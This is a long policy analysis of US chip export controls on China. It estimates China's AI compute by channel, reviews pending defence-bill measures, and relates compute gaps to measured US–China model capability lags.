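The November round may have been easier for Beijing to accept because it most directly affects data centres and chip suppliers outside China. Existing data centres have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, so all four suspensions will come up for renewal before the rule takes full effect. China's restraint in November is therefore only an early sign of how it will respond.

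China's ability to restrict rare earths will probably limit which new restrictions the United States risks, but not stop it from issuing more. The United States has been willing to act against intermediaries in Singapore and Malaysia. Putting CXMT on the Entity List or reviving the affiliates rule would hurt many more companies inside China and give Beijing a stronger reason to restrict rare earths again. This limit should loosen if the United States finds other suppliers of refined rare earths and magnets, but building refineries and magnet plants takes years.

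### What the reversals do to threats and promises

A threat to restrict chips can work even if the government carries it out only some of the time, because a large enough loss is worth avoiding even when it is not very likely. But a promise to supply chips is useful to a company only if the government keeps it for as long as the company needs them.

If a Chinese company expects to rely on Nvidia for five years and faces a 10% chance of a cut-off each year, it has a 59% chance of getting through all five years without one (0.9⁵). If the annual chance is one in three, as one cut-off every three years would suggest, that falls to 13%. These numbers are illustrative, but a company facing this kind of risk might pay more for a worse Chinese chip.

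American politics weakens the promise further. Both Republicans and Democrats in Congress have attacked the H200 sales, and the House committee released the licence records partly to show that BIS had approved exports to companies on a Pentagon list of alleged Chinese military companies. A buyer has to allow for the chance that Congress or the next president will end the sales, and no administration can offer much assurance against that.

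The threats have also weakened, though by less. The United States suspended its affiliates rule about six weeks after publishing it, once China had threatened the supply of rare earths. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that retaliation works. Companies that evade the rules may also expect leniency. Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman, complained in July that BIS's guidance of 31 May seemed to let Chinese companies keep Blackwell chips they should never have received. Kessler answered that companies without licences should report their own violations.

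But the United States can still impose a major restriction in the middle of a truce, as it did in the November round. Chinese companies that use American chips through foreign data centres have to take the threat of another restriction seriously, which helps explain why they keep stockpiling whatever they can get.

Because of these reversals, Chinese companies only partly believe US threats and hardly believe US promises. This weakens a strategy of dependence, which requires buyers to trust their supplier. It does less damage to a strategy of denial, which does not require China's trust. But denial requires keeping restrictions in place for years, and the US government has so far found that difficult whenever China had something to offer or withhold.

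## How much compute China has and what one more round could remove

A policy of denial is worth its diplomatic cost only if the next restriction takes away a meaningful amount of compute. ChinaTalk made the most complete count of what there is to take away. It covers four channels, roughly as they stood at the end of 2025:

| Channel | Median (H100e) | Range (H100e) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
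| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 16% |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 32% |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | 36% |
| **Total** | **2.8 million** | **1.8–4.8 million** | |

ChinaTalk describes 1.8 to 4.8 million as a 90% range, but its ends are the sums of the four estimates' low figures and high figures. The total would reach either end only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction. If their errors are unrelated, the 90% range is about 2.2 to 4 million.

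The estimate of legal imports is the most reliable because sellers report their revenue. Almost half of these imports are H20s, about 1.5 million slow chips that together equal 224,000 H100s. Huawei supplied about 700,000 H100 equivalents of the Chinese-designed compute. Alibaba's chip unit has sold an estimated 470,000 chips, but together they equal only 70,500 H100s.

### Counting the work instead of the chips

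A second ChinaTalk analyst estimated how much compute Chinese AI needs, without knowing the result of the first count. Chatbots, business customers, video recommendations, surveillance and other uses keep an estimated 237,000 H100e busy at any moment. Chips that serve users are busy perhaps 55% of the time, so this work needs about 431,000 H100e. Training takes about 298 million H100e-hours a year. A chip in a training cluster works for about 2,336 hours a year (four months at 80% use), so training needs another 128,000. The analyst then assumed that only 20% of all the chips China has bought are in service:

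(237,000 ÷ 0.55 + 298 million ÷ 2,336) ÷ 0.2 ≈ 2.8 million H100e

The match with the first count is less impressive than it looks, because the final step divides by 20%, a figure that comes from conversations and commonly quoted estimates. At 10% the total would be 5.6 million, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million.

That step may also count some idle chips twice, since the 55% already allows for chips waiting between requests. If 20% is the share of chips calculating at a given moment, the total is only about 1.4 million. It is also hard to believe that four-fifths of China's chips sit idle while companies pay triple for an H200 server, unless most of the idle ones are chips nobody wants.

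A ChinaTalk reader pointed to a Chinese government speech that put China's AI compute at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is 1,000 trillion operations a second. If the figure refers to 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100e, close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk counted in China, or about 800,000 H100e if it refers to 8-bit operations.

### Why Epoch AI's total is smaller

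Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or a little over 1 million H100e out of 20 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI's total for China is less than half of ChinaTalk's, mostly because the two counted different things. Epoch AI's figure covers only chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that rented chips count towards the cloud company that owns them.

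| H100e, end of 2025 | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Huawei chips | 1.2 million | Just over 1 million |
| Other Chinese designers | 0.2 million | Not counted |
| Smuggled chips (separate Epoch AI study) | 0.5 million | 0.7 million |
| **Inside China** | **1.8 million** | **About 1.7 million** |
| Rented abroad | 1.0 million | Not counted |

The two therefore roughly agree about how much compute is inside China. Epoch AI's later estimate from customs records, about 10% of world compute since 2022, is higher than its ownership figure partly because customs records include some smuggled hardware. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion worth of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion worth leaving for China.

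The amount of compute China rents is the main unknown. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated it at between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. King calculated the upper limit by taking the 20 million H100e sold worldwide and subtracting chips sold to China, chips owned by companies that don't rent them out, and chips that American AI labs use. Chinese companies could rent the remaining 9 million if they outbid everyone else. The lower limit comes from reported deals, and King thinks the true figure is probably close to it. If China rents 670,000 H100e, ChinaTalk's total would fall to 2.5 million.

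### The ratio between the two countries

About 72% of the world's AI compute is in the United States, on Epoch AI's customs-based estimate. The five largest American cloud and internet companies own almost the same share, 71%, by Epoch AI's count, though some of their chips are abroad. Applying 72% to the world total of 20 million gives 14.4 million H100e, so:

US–China ratio = 14.4 million ÷ 2.8 million ≈ 5

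At the end of 2025, US companies could use about five times as much compute as Chinese companies, by the central estimate. Dividing by ChinaTalk's high and low totals gives a range of 3 to 8 times. The central ratio rises to about 8 when rented compute is excluded and only the compute each country had at home is counted.

Such ratios go out of date quickly as new chips are added. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI, so about 13 million of the 20 million H100e arrived that year. Epoch AI estimates that additions have been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so the world may add some 33 million H100e in 2026. If 72% again goes to the United States, it would add about 24 million. Chinese designers should supply about 1.1 million. Even with another 480,000 smuggled in, as in 2025, and up to 100,000 H200s, China would add less than 1.7 million at home, and the United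 States would add about 14 times as much. The overall ratio has probably widened during 2026, unless Chinese companies have rented much more compute.

### A forecast for 2026 and what happened

A forecast from the first half of 2026 put the number of chips China would acquire that year, excluding rented ones, at about 320,000 B300-equivalents, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. At 2.5 H100e per B300, that is about 800,000 H100e, with a range of 375,000 to 1.5 million.

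| Source | Forecast for 2026 (H100e) | Likely outcome (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legally imported H200s | 480,000 | Under 100,000 |
| Huawei chips made in China | 200,000 | 880,000 |
| Smuggled chips, and Huawei chips made illegally abroad | 120,000 | Unknown; 480,000 if smuggling matched 2025 |
| **Total** | **800,000** | **About 1 to 1.5 million** |

The outcome probably falls within the forecast's range, but with nearly the opposite mix of imported and domestic chips. Beijing kept most of the H200s out, and Huawei made over four times as much compute as the forecast expected, partly by using slower memory in the 950PR. IFP also underestimated Chinese chipmakers when it put their 2026 output at 1–2% of American production. Huawei's output alone is now likely to be 3.8% of Nvidia's.

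Huawei could not meet demand in any case, so the two surprises offset each other only by chance. This is not proof that China replaces whatever it loses.

### Removing one channel at a time

The next table starts from ChinaTalk's medians and removes one channel completely. It then assumes that Chinese companies make up half of the loss through other channels. The US total stays at 14.4 million H100e.

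| Channel removed | China's total with no replacement | US–China ratio | China's total with half replaced | US–China ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 million | 5.1 | | |
| Legal imports | 2.4 million | 6.0 | 2.6 million | 5.5 |
| Smuggled chips | 2.4 million | 6.0 | 2.6 million | 5.5 |
| Chinese-designed chips | 1.9 million | 7.4 | 2.4 million | 6.0 |
| Rented abroad | 1.8 million | 7.9 | 2.3 million | 6.2 |

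Closing any single channel would not raise the ratio to 10, and if half the lost compute were replaced, the ratio would not rise much above 6. The starting ratio could be anywhere from 3 to 8, and that range is larger than the effect of closing any one channel.

The table also makes the restrictions look more effective than they are, because one more round could take away only the compute China rents. It could remove at most about 36% of what China had at the end of 2025, or 27% if King's lower figure for renting is right. For the other three channels, a new round would affect only what China adds afterward.

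Rented chips matter more for training than their share of total compute suggests. ChinaTalk points out that training needs China's best chips, such as H800s and smuggled Blackwells. Those chips, together with the A100s, the A800s and everything rented, come to about 1.7 million H100e well suited to large training runs, and about three-fifths of that is rented.

How much lost compute China can replace depends on the channel. A company that can no longer rent Blackwells abroad may buy smuggled ones. Beijing could also release the H200s waiting in Hong Kong. These would replace 58% of ChinaTalk's estimate of rented compute if there really are 600,000 of them, but less than a tenth if Nvidia's accounts are a better guide to the number. Domestic chips could replace very little of the lost compute while memory is scarce.

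### What the pending bills would reach

Congress may soon write several new restrictions into law. On 8 December 2026, a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which would further restrict China's access to chips and chipmaking tools (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The House could vote within days, but the Senate must also approve the text.

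Its prospects are good. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, described Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed, and noted that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Individual measures can still be dropped, as happened in 2025, when Nvidia, with White House support, got a similar chip provision removed.

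| Measure | Channel | When it would start to act | Status on 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location or inventory checks (Chip Security Act) | Smuggled chips | Up to a year after enactment | In the defence bill |
| Licences for remote access | Rented chips | From 17 February 2027 under the existing rule | In the defence bill; separate bill passed the House |
| Ban on Blackwell sales for 18 months (AI Overwatch Act) | Legal imports | On enactment | In the defence bill |
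| Matching Dutch and Japanese tool controls (MATCH Act) | Chinese production | After 150 days for allies to act; slower effect on output | In the defence bill, softened |
| Limits on parts and servicing | Chinese production | As machines wear out or break | In the MATCH Act, as a licence requirement |
| Tighter HBM enforcement | Chinese production | Within months | Possible under existing rules |

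**Location checks.** A trusted server can send a chip a signal and time the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply from Shenzhen to a server in Singapore takes at least 26 milliseconds. A chip in Singapore should reply much faster. The check can show that a chip has left the region, but it can't pinpoint the chip's location.

The bill may not require such checks. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) found that the version a House committee passed in March would let the Commerce Department choose periodic on-site audits instead. Rehman objected that a smuggler who knows when inspectors are coming can borrow or move chips, so inspections should be random. The committee's version also gave the department up to a year to require any security mechanism.

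Nvidia may act sooner. Faisal reported that the company will require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can track its processors for American audits. If any kind of check halved smuggling from its 2025 level, China would lose about 240,000 H100e a year, or 14% of the compute it probably added at home in 2026.

The November 2026 rule already requires licences for remote access, so a statute would remove little additional compute, but it would help the policy last. BIS can revise its own rule, and a president could offer to relax it in trade talks. The defence bill would oblige the Commerce Department to require licences. A clear law would also make BIS's earlier, looser view of renting compute less useful in court challenges to the rule.

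**The Blackwell ban** would remove almost no compute today, because the administration already refuses to let Nvidia sell Blackwell chips to China. But it would block a relaxation that could outweigh everything else in the table. IFP estimated that with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would obtain 31 times as much new compute as China in 2026. If Washington allowed sales of the B30A, a Blackwell chip that Nvidia proposed for China, the United States would obtain less than four times as much. The ban would last only 18 months, until about the middle of 2028 if the bill becomes law in December. The bill would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.

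**Tools and servicing.** The MATCH Act would press allies to restrict more chipmaking tools. Chris McGuire, who wrote the CFR analysis of Huawei's output, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the bill was weaker than its original version but would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several critical tools that China can now buy. The effect could be large by 2028. If a lack of tools kept CXMT at 30,000 HBM wafers a month, the level expected for the end of 2026, rather than 100,000, Huawei's output from domestic memory would be less than a third of the forecast rate, assuming the same yields.

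CXMT has already stockpiled some of those tools, and only limits on parts and servicing can affect machines already in China. The negotiators softened those limits. According to Faisal, the earlier text banned ASML and other suppliers from servicing restricted tools in China, while the revised text would let them do so with American permission. The effect will depend on how many licences BIS grants, and its record with the H200 suggests that number can change quickly.

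**HBM enforcement.** Huawei will probably get only about 40,000 H100e from newly smuggled HBM in 2026, so even perfect enforcement would have reduced its output by less than 5%. Enforcement becomes more important if the tool controls work, because Huawei will have more reason to smuggle HBM if it can't get enough from CXMT.

### Whether each further round achieves less

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that rivals will get around any single point of control. The channel figures support this, at least for partial restrictions, but they don't imply that each further round achieves less than the last.

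Suppose that Chinese companies can replace half of any lost rented compute with smuggled chips, and half of any lost smuggled chips by renting more. Suppose also that legal imports and domestic production stay the same. Starting from ChinaTalk's 2.8 million H100e:

| Action | Compute removed by this action | China's total afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Stop smuggling while renting continues | 230,000 | 2.6 million |
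| Stop renting while smuggling continues | 510,000 | 2.3 million |
| Stop smuggling after renting has stopped | 970,000 | 1.4 million |

Stopping smuggling removes about four times as much compute if renting has already ended, because it then also removes the smuggled chips that replaced the rented ones. These numbers are idealised, since no government will stop either channel completely and the chips already smuggled will keep working. Still, they help explain why a round that closes one of two similar channels can look like a failure, and why the next round may achieve much more. Chatham House makes a related argument for several layers of control, which are harder to get around all at once.

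Each new round of restrictions would have less effect once the United States had closed the main routes to foreign chips. China would then depend on its own production, and further rounds could only slow the growth of that production by restricting tools, parts and memory.

The order of the measures therefore matters as well as their number. The remote-access rule applies to existing data centres from February 2027. If the defence bill becomes law at the end of December 2026 and the final text keeps the one-year limit, the Commerce Department could wait until the end of 2027 to require location checks. For about ten months, Chinese companies that lose their rented chips would have a strong reason to buy smuggled ones, and nobody would yet have to track those chips.

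## How a compute shortage becomes a lag in AI capability

Ending China's access to rented chips would raise the ratio of American to Chinese compute from about 5 to between 6 and 8. To judge whether this is worthwhile, a government needs to know how many months it would add to the capability lag, the time between an American model and an equally capable Chinese one. A simple formula converts a sevenfold compute gap into a lag of about a year. Most measured lags are shorter, between four and ten months.

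### From a ratio to a delay

Suppose the leading country has *k* times as much compute as its rival, and compute in both countries grows *g*-fold a year. After *t* years the rival has *g*ᵗ times as much as it has now. It reaches the leader's present level when *g*ᵗ = *k*, so:

delay in years = ln *k* ÷ ln *g*

Developers also keep finding better methods, so they need less compute each year to build a model of the same ability. If better methods make each unit of compute worth *a* times as much every year, and both countries use them, the delay shrinks to:

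delay in years = ln *k* ÷ ln(*g* × *a*)

With *k* = 7, *g* = 2.5 and *a* = 3, the delay is 2.1 years (1.95 ÷ 0.92) if only compute growth is counted, and just under one year (1.95 ÷ 2.01) if better methods are counted too.

A ratio of 7 is plausible for late 2026, since the central estimate was 5 a year earlier and the gap has probably widened. *g* matches the growth in sales of AI chips. The world's installed compute grew faster in 2025, roughly tripling, and with *g* = 3 the delay would be 11 months.

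The value of *a* is much less certain. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, with 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. It estimates that DeepSeek used 3.4 × 10²⁴, about a sixth as many, for V3, which came out 21 months later and scored higher on general ability. This implies that methods improved at least 2.8-fold a year. But V3 also beat Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released only six months before it, with about an eighth of the estimated compute, which would imply an implausible 55-fold improvement a year. DeepSeek probably just used compute more efficiently than Anthropic, so a value of 3 is a reasonable assumption rather than a measurement.

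| Compute ratio (*k*) | Delay from compute alone | Delay with better methods |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14 months | 7 months |
| 5 | 21 months | 10 months |
| 7 | 25 months | 12 months |
| 14 | 35 months | 16 months |

China's lag grows with the logarithm of the ratio of US to Chinese compute, so each doubling of that ratio adds the same amount, about four months after accounting for better methods. Cutting off all rented compute would remove about a third of China's total but add only about 2.6 months to its lag, or about 1.2 months if Chinese companies replaced half of what they lost.

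### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that compute grows equally fast in both countries, which was probably not true in 2026. If Chinese companies rented no more compute than the year before, their total grew about 1.6-fold, while the American total grew about 2.7-fold. American compute would then be about 8.5 times China's at the end of the year. The United States would have been at China's present level 12 months ago, but China would need 16 months to reach the present American level because its compute grows more slowly. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) points out that people usually quote the 12-month type of figure, which looks back, although a government worried about the future should care more about the 16-month type.

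The 12-month estimate also assumes that both countries use the same methods. If Chinese developers improved their methods only twofold a year, they would need 14 or 15 months to reach the present American level, and the lag would keep growing.

Finally, it assumes that the best lab in each country has a similar share of the national total. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American developers with dozens in China. OpenAI used 2 to 3 million H100e at the end of 2025, about as much as all of China. A Chinese lab with a tenth of its country's compute would have had about a ninth of OpenAI's, which implies a lag of 13 months. With a twentieth of the country's compute, the lag would be 17 months. Having many strong labs may help China in other ways, but on this reasoning it should make the best Chinese model worse.

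### Measured lags

Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, adjusting for each test's difficulty. American models have set every record on the index since 2023. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

That average includes no model released after December 2025, but Epoch AI has since published scores up to August 2026. The table compares each Chinese model with two record-setting American models, the last one it beat and the first one it did not. The Chinese model's lag is somewhere between the ages of those two American models.

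| Chinese model | Released | Score | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 1.1–4.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 7.5–8.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 148.2 | 5.7–7.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | April 2026 | 151.0 | 5.0–6.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 149.2 | 8.5–10.4 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 157.3 | 4.4–5.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, updated | August 2026 | 155.2 | 6.2–8.0 |

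The scores are estimates, and Kimi K3's 90% range of 154.7 to 159.7 would put its lag between about three and eight months.

The US government has made its own measurement. CAISI (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine sets of tasks in mathematics, science, software, cybersecurity and abstract reasoning. It then treated the models like students sitting the same exam and estimated an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task:

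probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

On this scale, V4 Pro was about as good as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.5, scored 460 points higher. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 92% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time.

V4 Pro has a similar lag on Epoch AI's scores, but one model is a poor measure of a country's lag. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, was only five to six months behind on those scores. CAISI called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, but it may not have evaluated the most capable model in China.

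### DeepSeek as evidence

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, at most about four months behind leading US models. It had trained V3, the model underlying R1, on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. R1 therefore showed how much a good team could do with chips that the first broad round of restrictions allowed. Many people took it as proof that the restrictions had failed, but it could not show what effect the later rounds would have.

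DeepSeek's later models have been further behind, by six to ten months. This and DeepSeek's failed attempt to train R2 on Huawei chips both fit the view that restrictions take effect slowly, as old chips age and foreign competitors buy new ones. However, Moonshot, also in China and under the same rules, did better than DeepSeek, so chips cannot explain the whole change.

The American frontier also began advancing faster. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose by 6 points a year until reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and by 14 points a year after that. A model 7 points behind the frontier would have been 14 months behind at the old pace but is 6 months behind at the new one. So the lag in months can shrink while the difference in ability stays the same.

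### Why the measures disagree

The choice of tests makes a large difference. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro appeared to be about two months behind. CAISI's results show where the other six months came from:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
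| Abstract reasoning (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, private) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Cybersecurity puzzles (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% |

V4 Pro nearly matched the American models in mathematics and science, where the best scores were already too close to 100% to separate strong models. It did much worse on the two tests whose tasks were not public. Public questions can end up in a model's training data, and developers can train for the kind of task they know a test contains.

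CAISI committed to a set of tests before seeing the results, so it could not pick ones the Chinese model did badly on. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cautions that the agency probably has a political agenda, and notes that an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis shows a steady gap, while CAISI's results show a widening one. The objection is fair, but Epoch AI's separate measurement makes it unlikely that CAISI greatly exaggerated V4 Pro's lag.

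Other measures are percentages, which are hard to interpret. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) describes a gap of 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models in Stanford University's AI Index. This figure compares ratings on Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. If the leading rating is around 1,500, a 2.7% gap is about 40 points, and users would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. But the scale's starting point is arbitrary. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points from every rating, the same models would be 8% apart.

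Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company, also measures the gap in percentages. It put the gap at 10% to 15% on average over the year before mid-2026, 9% in May and 6% in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October the gap was about 3%, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in the state newspaper China Daily. The fall is large enough to suggest real progress on the tests Bloomberg Intelligence uses, but we cannot convert it into months without knowing how fast the leading score was rising.

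Measures of the lag can differ widely for a single model, as they do for Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI on Arena at building the visible parts of websites. scaling01 estimated that it was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's. Agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index by weight. Moonshot's own list of 35 tests had a similar emphasis, with 24 for agents or vision and none for cybersecurity.

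K3 was much weaker in cybersecurity. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by British and American government testers, tested K3 on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. On 41 known flaws in a web browser's software, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so about 20 times. The study was preliminary, however, and K3 did complete the network attack in one of ten attempts.

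In general ability, the best Chinese model in mid-2026 therefore probably lagged by four to eight months. The lag was shorter for web programming and longer for hacking. British testers estimated a similar lag for models with published weights, the best of which are mostly Chinese. Their estimate was four to seven months, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

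### Why the lag is shorter than the compute gap implies

The formula can also convert a measured lag into the compute ratio that would explain it. With the same growth rates, a lag of five months implies that the leader has 2.3 times as much compute, and a lag of eight months implies 3.8 times. If the true ratio is 7, Chinese developers have some advantage equivalent to two to three times their compute. Alternatively, methods may be improving much faster than assumed. If they improved 11-fold a year, that would explain a seven-month lag without any special advantage, but little evidence supports a rate that high.

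Training compute for single models shows the same pattern. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about an eleventh of Epoch's speculative estimate for GPT-5. The formula converts that gap into a lag of more than 14 months, but K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it.

One reason is that Chinese labs work hard on efficiency. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, told a congressional committee that American labs do too, but that the compute shortage makes efficiency more central to Chinese research. In a step called attention, a model relates each piece of text to the others. DeepSeek developed a form of attention that skips many of these comparisons, and Moonshot built a different version that handles up to a million pieces of text much more efficiently. Chinese labs also store models' internal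 numbers at low precision to save memory.

Chinese labs publish many of their efficiency methods, and other labs copy them. Z.ai, for example, adopted DeepSeek's attention method. Publication helps followers more than leaders, since followers can skip the experiments that failed. But it also lets American labs use Chinese ideas with far more compute, so efficiency work narrows the gap only while American labs are slower to adopt it.

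Another reason is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This saves compute because the stronger model's developer has already done the research that made its answers good. The American developers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all reported large distillation campaigns, and Chan says those responsible used networks of accounts to hide. According to The Decoder's article on Kimi K3, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models.

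Nobody outside the labs knows how much of the progress comes from distillation. scaling01 found that since about August to October 2025, Chinese labs had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index despite having less compute. The possible explanations scaling01 listed include distillation, that following is easier than leading, that developers can train for the skills the index tests, and that the comparison covered only the two fastest-growing Chinese labs. Chan argues that distillation can improve a model only so far, and that Chinese papers contain real innovations that American researchers recognise. K3's results fit both views, since imitation might explain its polished web pages better than its skill at writing the low-level programs that make AI chips run efficiently.

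Chinese developers may also be focusing on fewer uses of AI. Chan says Beijing wants to spread AI through industry and public services rather than build artificial general intelligence, a system that can match people at most tasks, although DeepSeek and Alibaba do talk about building one. A lab that concentrates on programming and cheap everyday use can come close to the frontier in those areas while neglecting others. This would explain the uneven results, but a score that covers many fields should largely correct for it.

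American labs' unreleased models, by contrast, make the measured lag look shorter than it is. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it and more than three months before the company released Fable 5, a public model of similar ability. scaling01 estimated that Moonshot would match Mythos Preview in late December, 8.6 months after the announcement, and that Chinese labs would take 11 months if they followed their overall trend. Both estimates used a preliminary score for Kimi K3 that turned out slightly too low, so the actual lags may be a little shorter. scaling01 also thought that American labs' more thorough safety testing might hide another month of lag.

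More compute does not guarantee a better model, even for labs that can buy any chip they want. By August 2026, the best models from Meta and xAI scored 155.2 and 156.2 on Epoch AI's index, slightly below Moonshot's Kimi K3. The differences are within the margin of error, but xAI has long had far more compute than Moonshot can plausibly have had.

### Where the shortage hurts most

The final training run for a good model takes only a small part of a country's compute. Suppose that chips reach 40% of their rated 16-bit speed and that a run lasts 90 days. On Epoch AI's estimates of the operations involved:

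| Model | Operations | H100s needed for 90 days | Share of China's compute at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 1,900 | 0.07% |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 21,000 | 0.8% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 160,000 | 6% |

China as a whole could have carried out any of these runs, although few Chinese labs could have gathered the chips for the largest. The figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative, and the newest models probably need more compute. Still, a compute shortage first limits how many experiments a lab can run beforehand and how many people can use the model afterwards, rather than the size of the best model.

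Chinese developers have complained about the shortage for years. AI Frontiers reported that Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that money had never been his company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". DeepSeek still went on to release R1, its greatest success. In 2025 Wang Qi, a senior executive at Tencent's cloud business, suggested that a lack of advanced chips could slow AI adoption by making AI scarcer or more expensive to run.

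These founders have reason to overstate the shortage to excuse falling behind, or to play it down to attract customers or please Beijing. DeepSeek's decision to restrict access to its service after releasing R1 is better evidence than their statements, because turning away customers costs money.

A compute shortage can delay new models by limiting the experiments that produce next year's methods. Moonshot expects its usual six months between major releases to stretch to 12 or more if it loses all its foreign computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Longer intervals increase the average lag even if each new model is as close to the frontier at release as before. A model that is five months behind at release is 11 months behind just before a replacement arrives six months later, or 17 months behind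 if the replacement takes a year. Other Chinese labs will release models in between, so the country's lag would grow by less than Moonshot's.

Publishing a model's weights partly makes up for a shortage of chips to run it, because anyone can then run the model on their own hardware. CAISI, for example, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on Nvidia H200s and B200s. China Daily reported that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, with about 85 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) in 30 days. That is strong evidence of demand, but not of how much computing power China has, since companies in other countries may have processed many of those requests.

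Chips that count toward China's total compute may also be hard to use. Yu Xiaohui, the former head of a Chinese government research institute, told China Daily that domestic chips often run on different software systems, so developers spend time adapting models to each one. H100-equivalent totals don't account for that time.

### What changed in November 2026

In November 2026, the remote-access rule threatened Chinese labs' use of rented chips, while American labs were blocking distillation more aggressively. Chinese developers had long relied on both rented chips and distillation, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible lag at up to nine months.

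The formula gives a similar figure. K3's lag of about five months implies that Chinese labs' special advantages are worth three times their compute. Losing all rented chips without replacing any would add 2.6 months to that lag. If better blocking of distillation reduced the advantage from threefold to twofold, the lag would grow by another 2.4 months, to about ten months. The 2.4-month figure is a guess, but it suggests that blocking distillation could matter about as much as cutting off rented chips, the largest remaining source of foreign chips.

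The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reported that new models from Z.ai and DeepSeek were already late. The remote-access rule can explain only part of the delay, because it had been in force for a week and existing data centres could keep serving Chinese customers until February 2027. Some operators may have dropped those customers early. The blocks on distillation, which needed no grace period, are at least as likely a cause.

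### How much of the lag the restrictions caused

Nobody can observe what the lag would have been without the restrictions. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and was now two to three months behind. His figures are at the optimistic end, but by most measures the lag has shrunk. The restrictions did not stop Chinese labs from partly catching up, though the labs might have caught up further without them.

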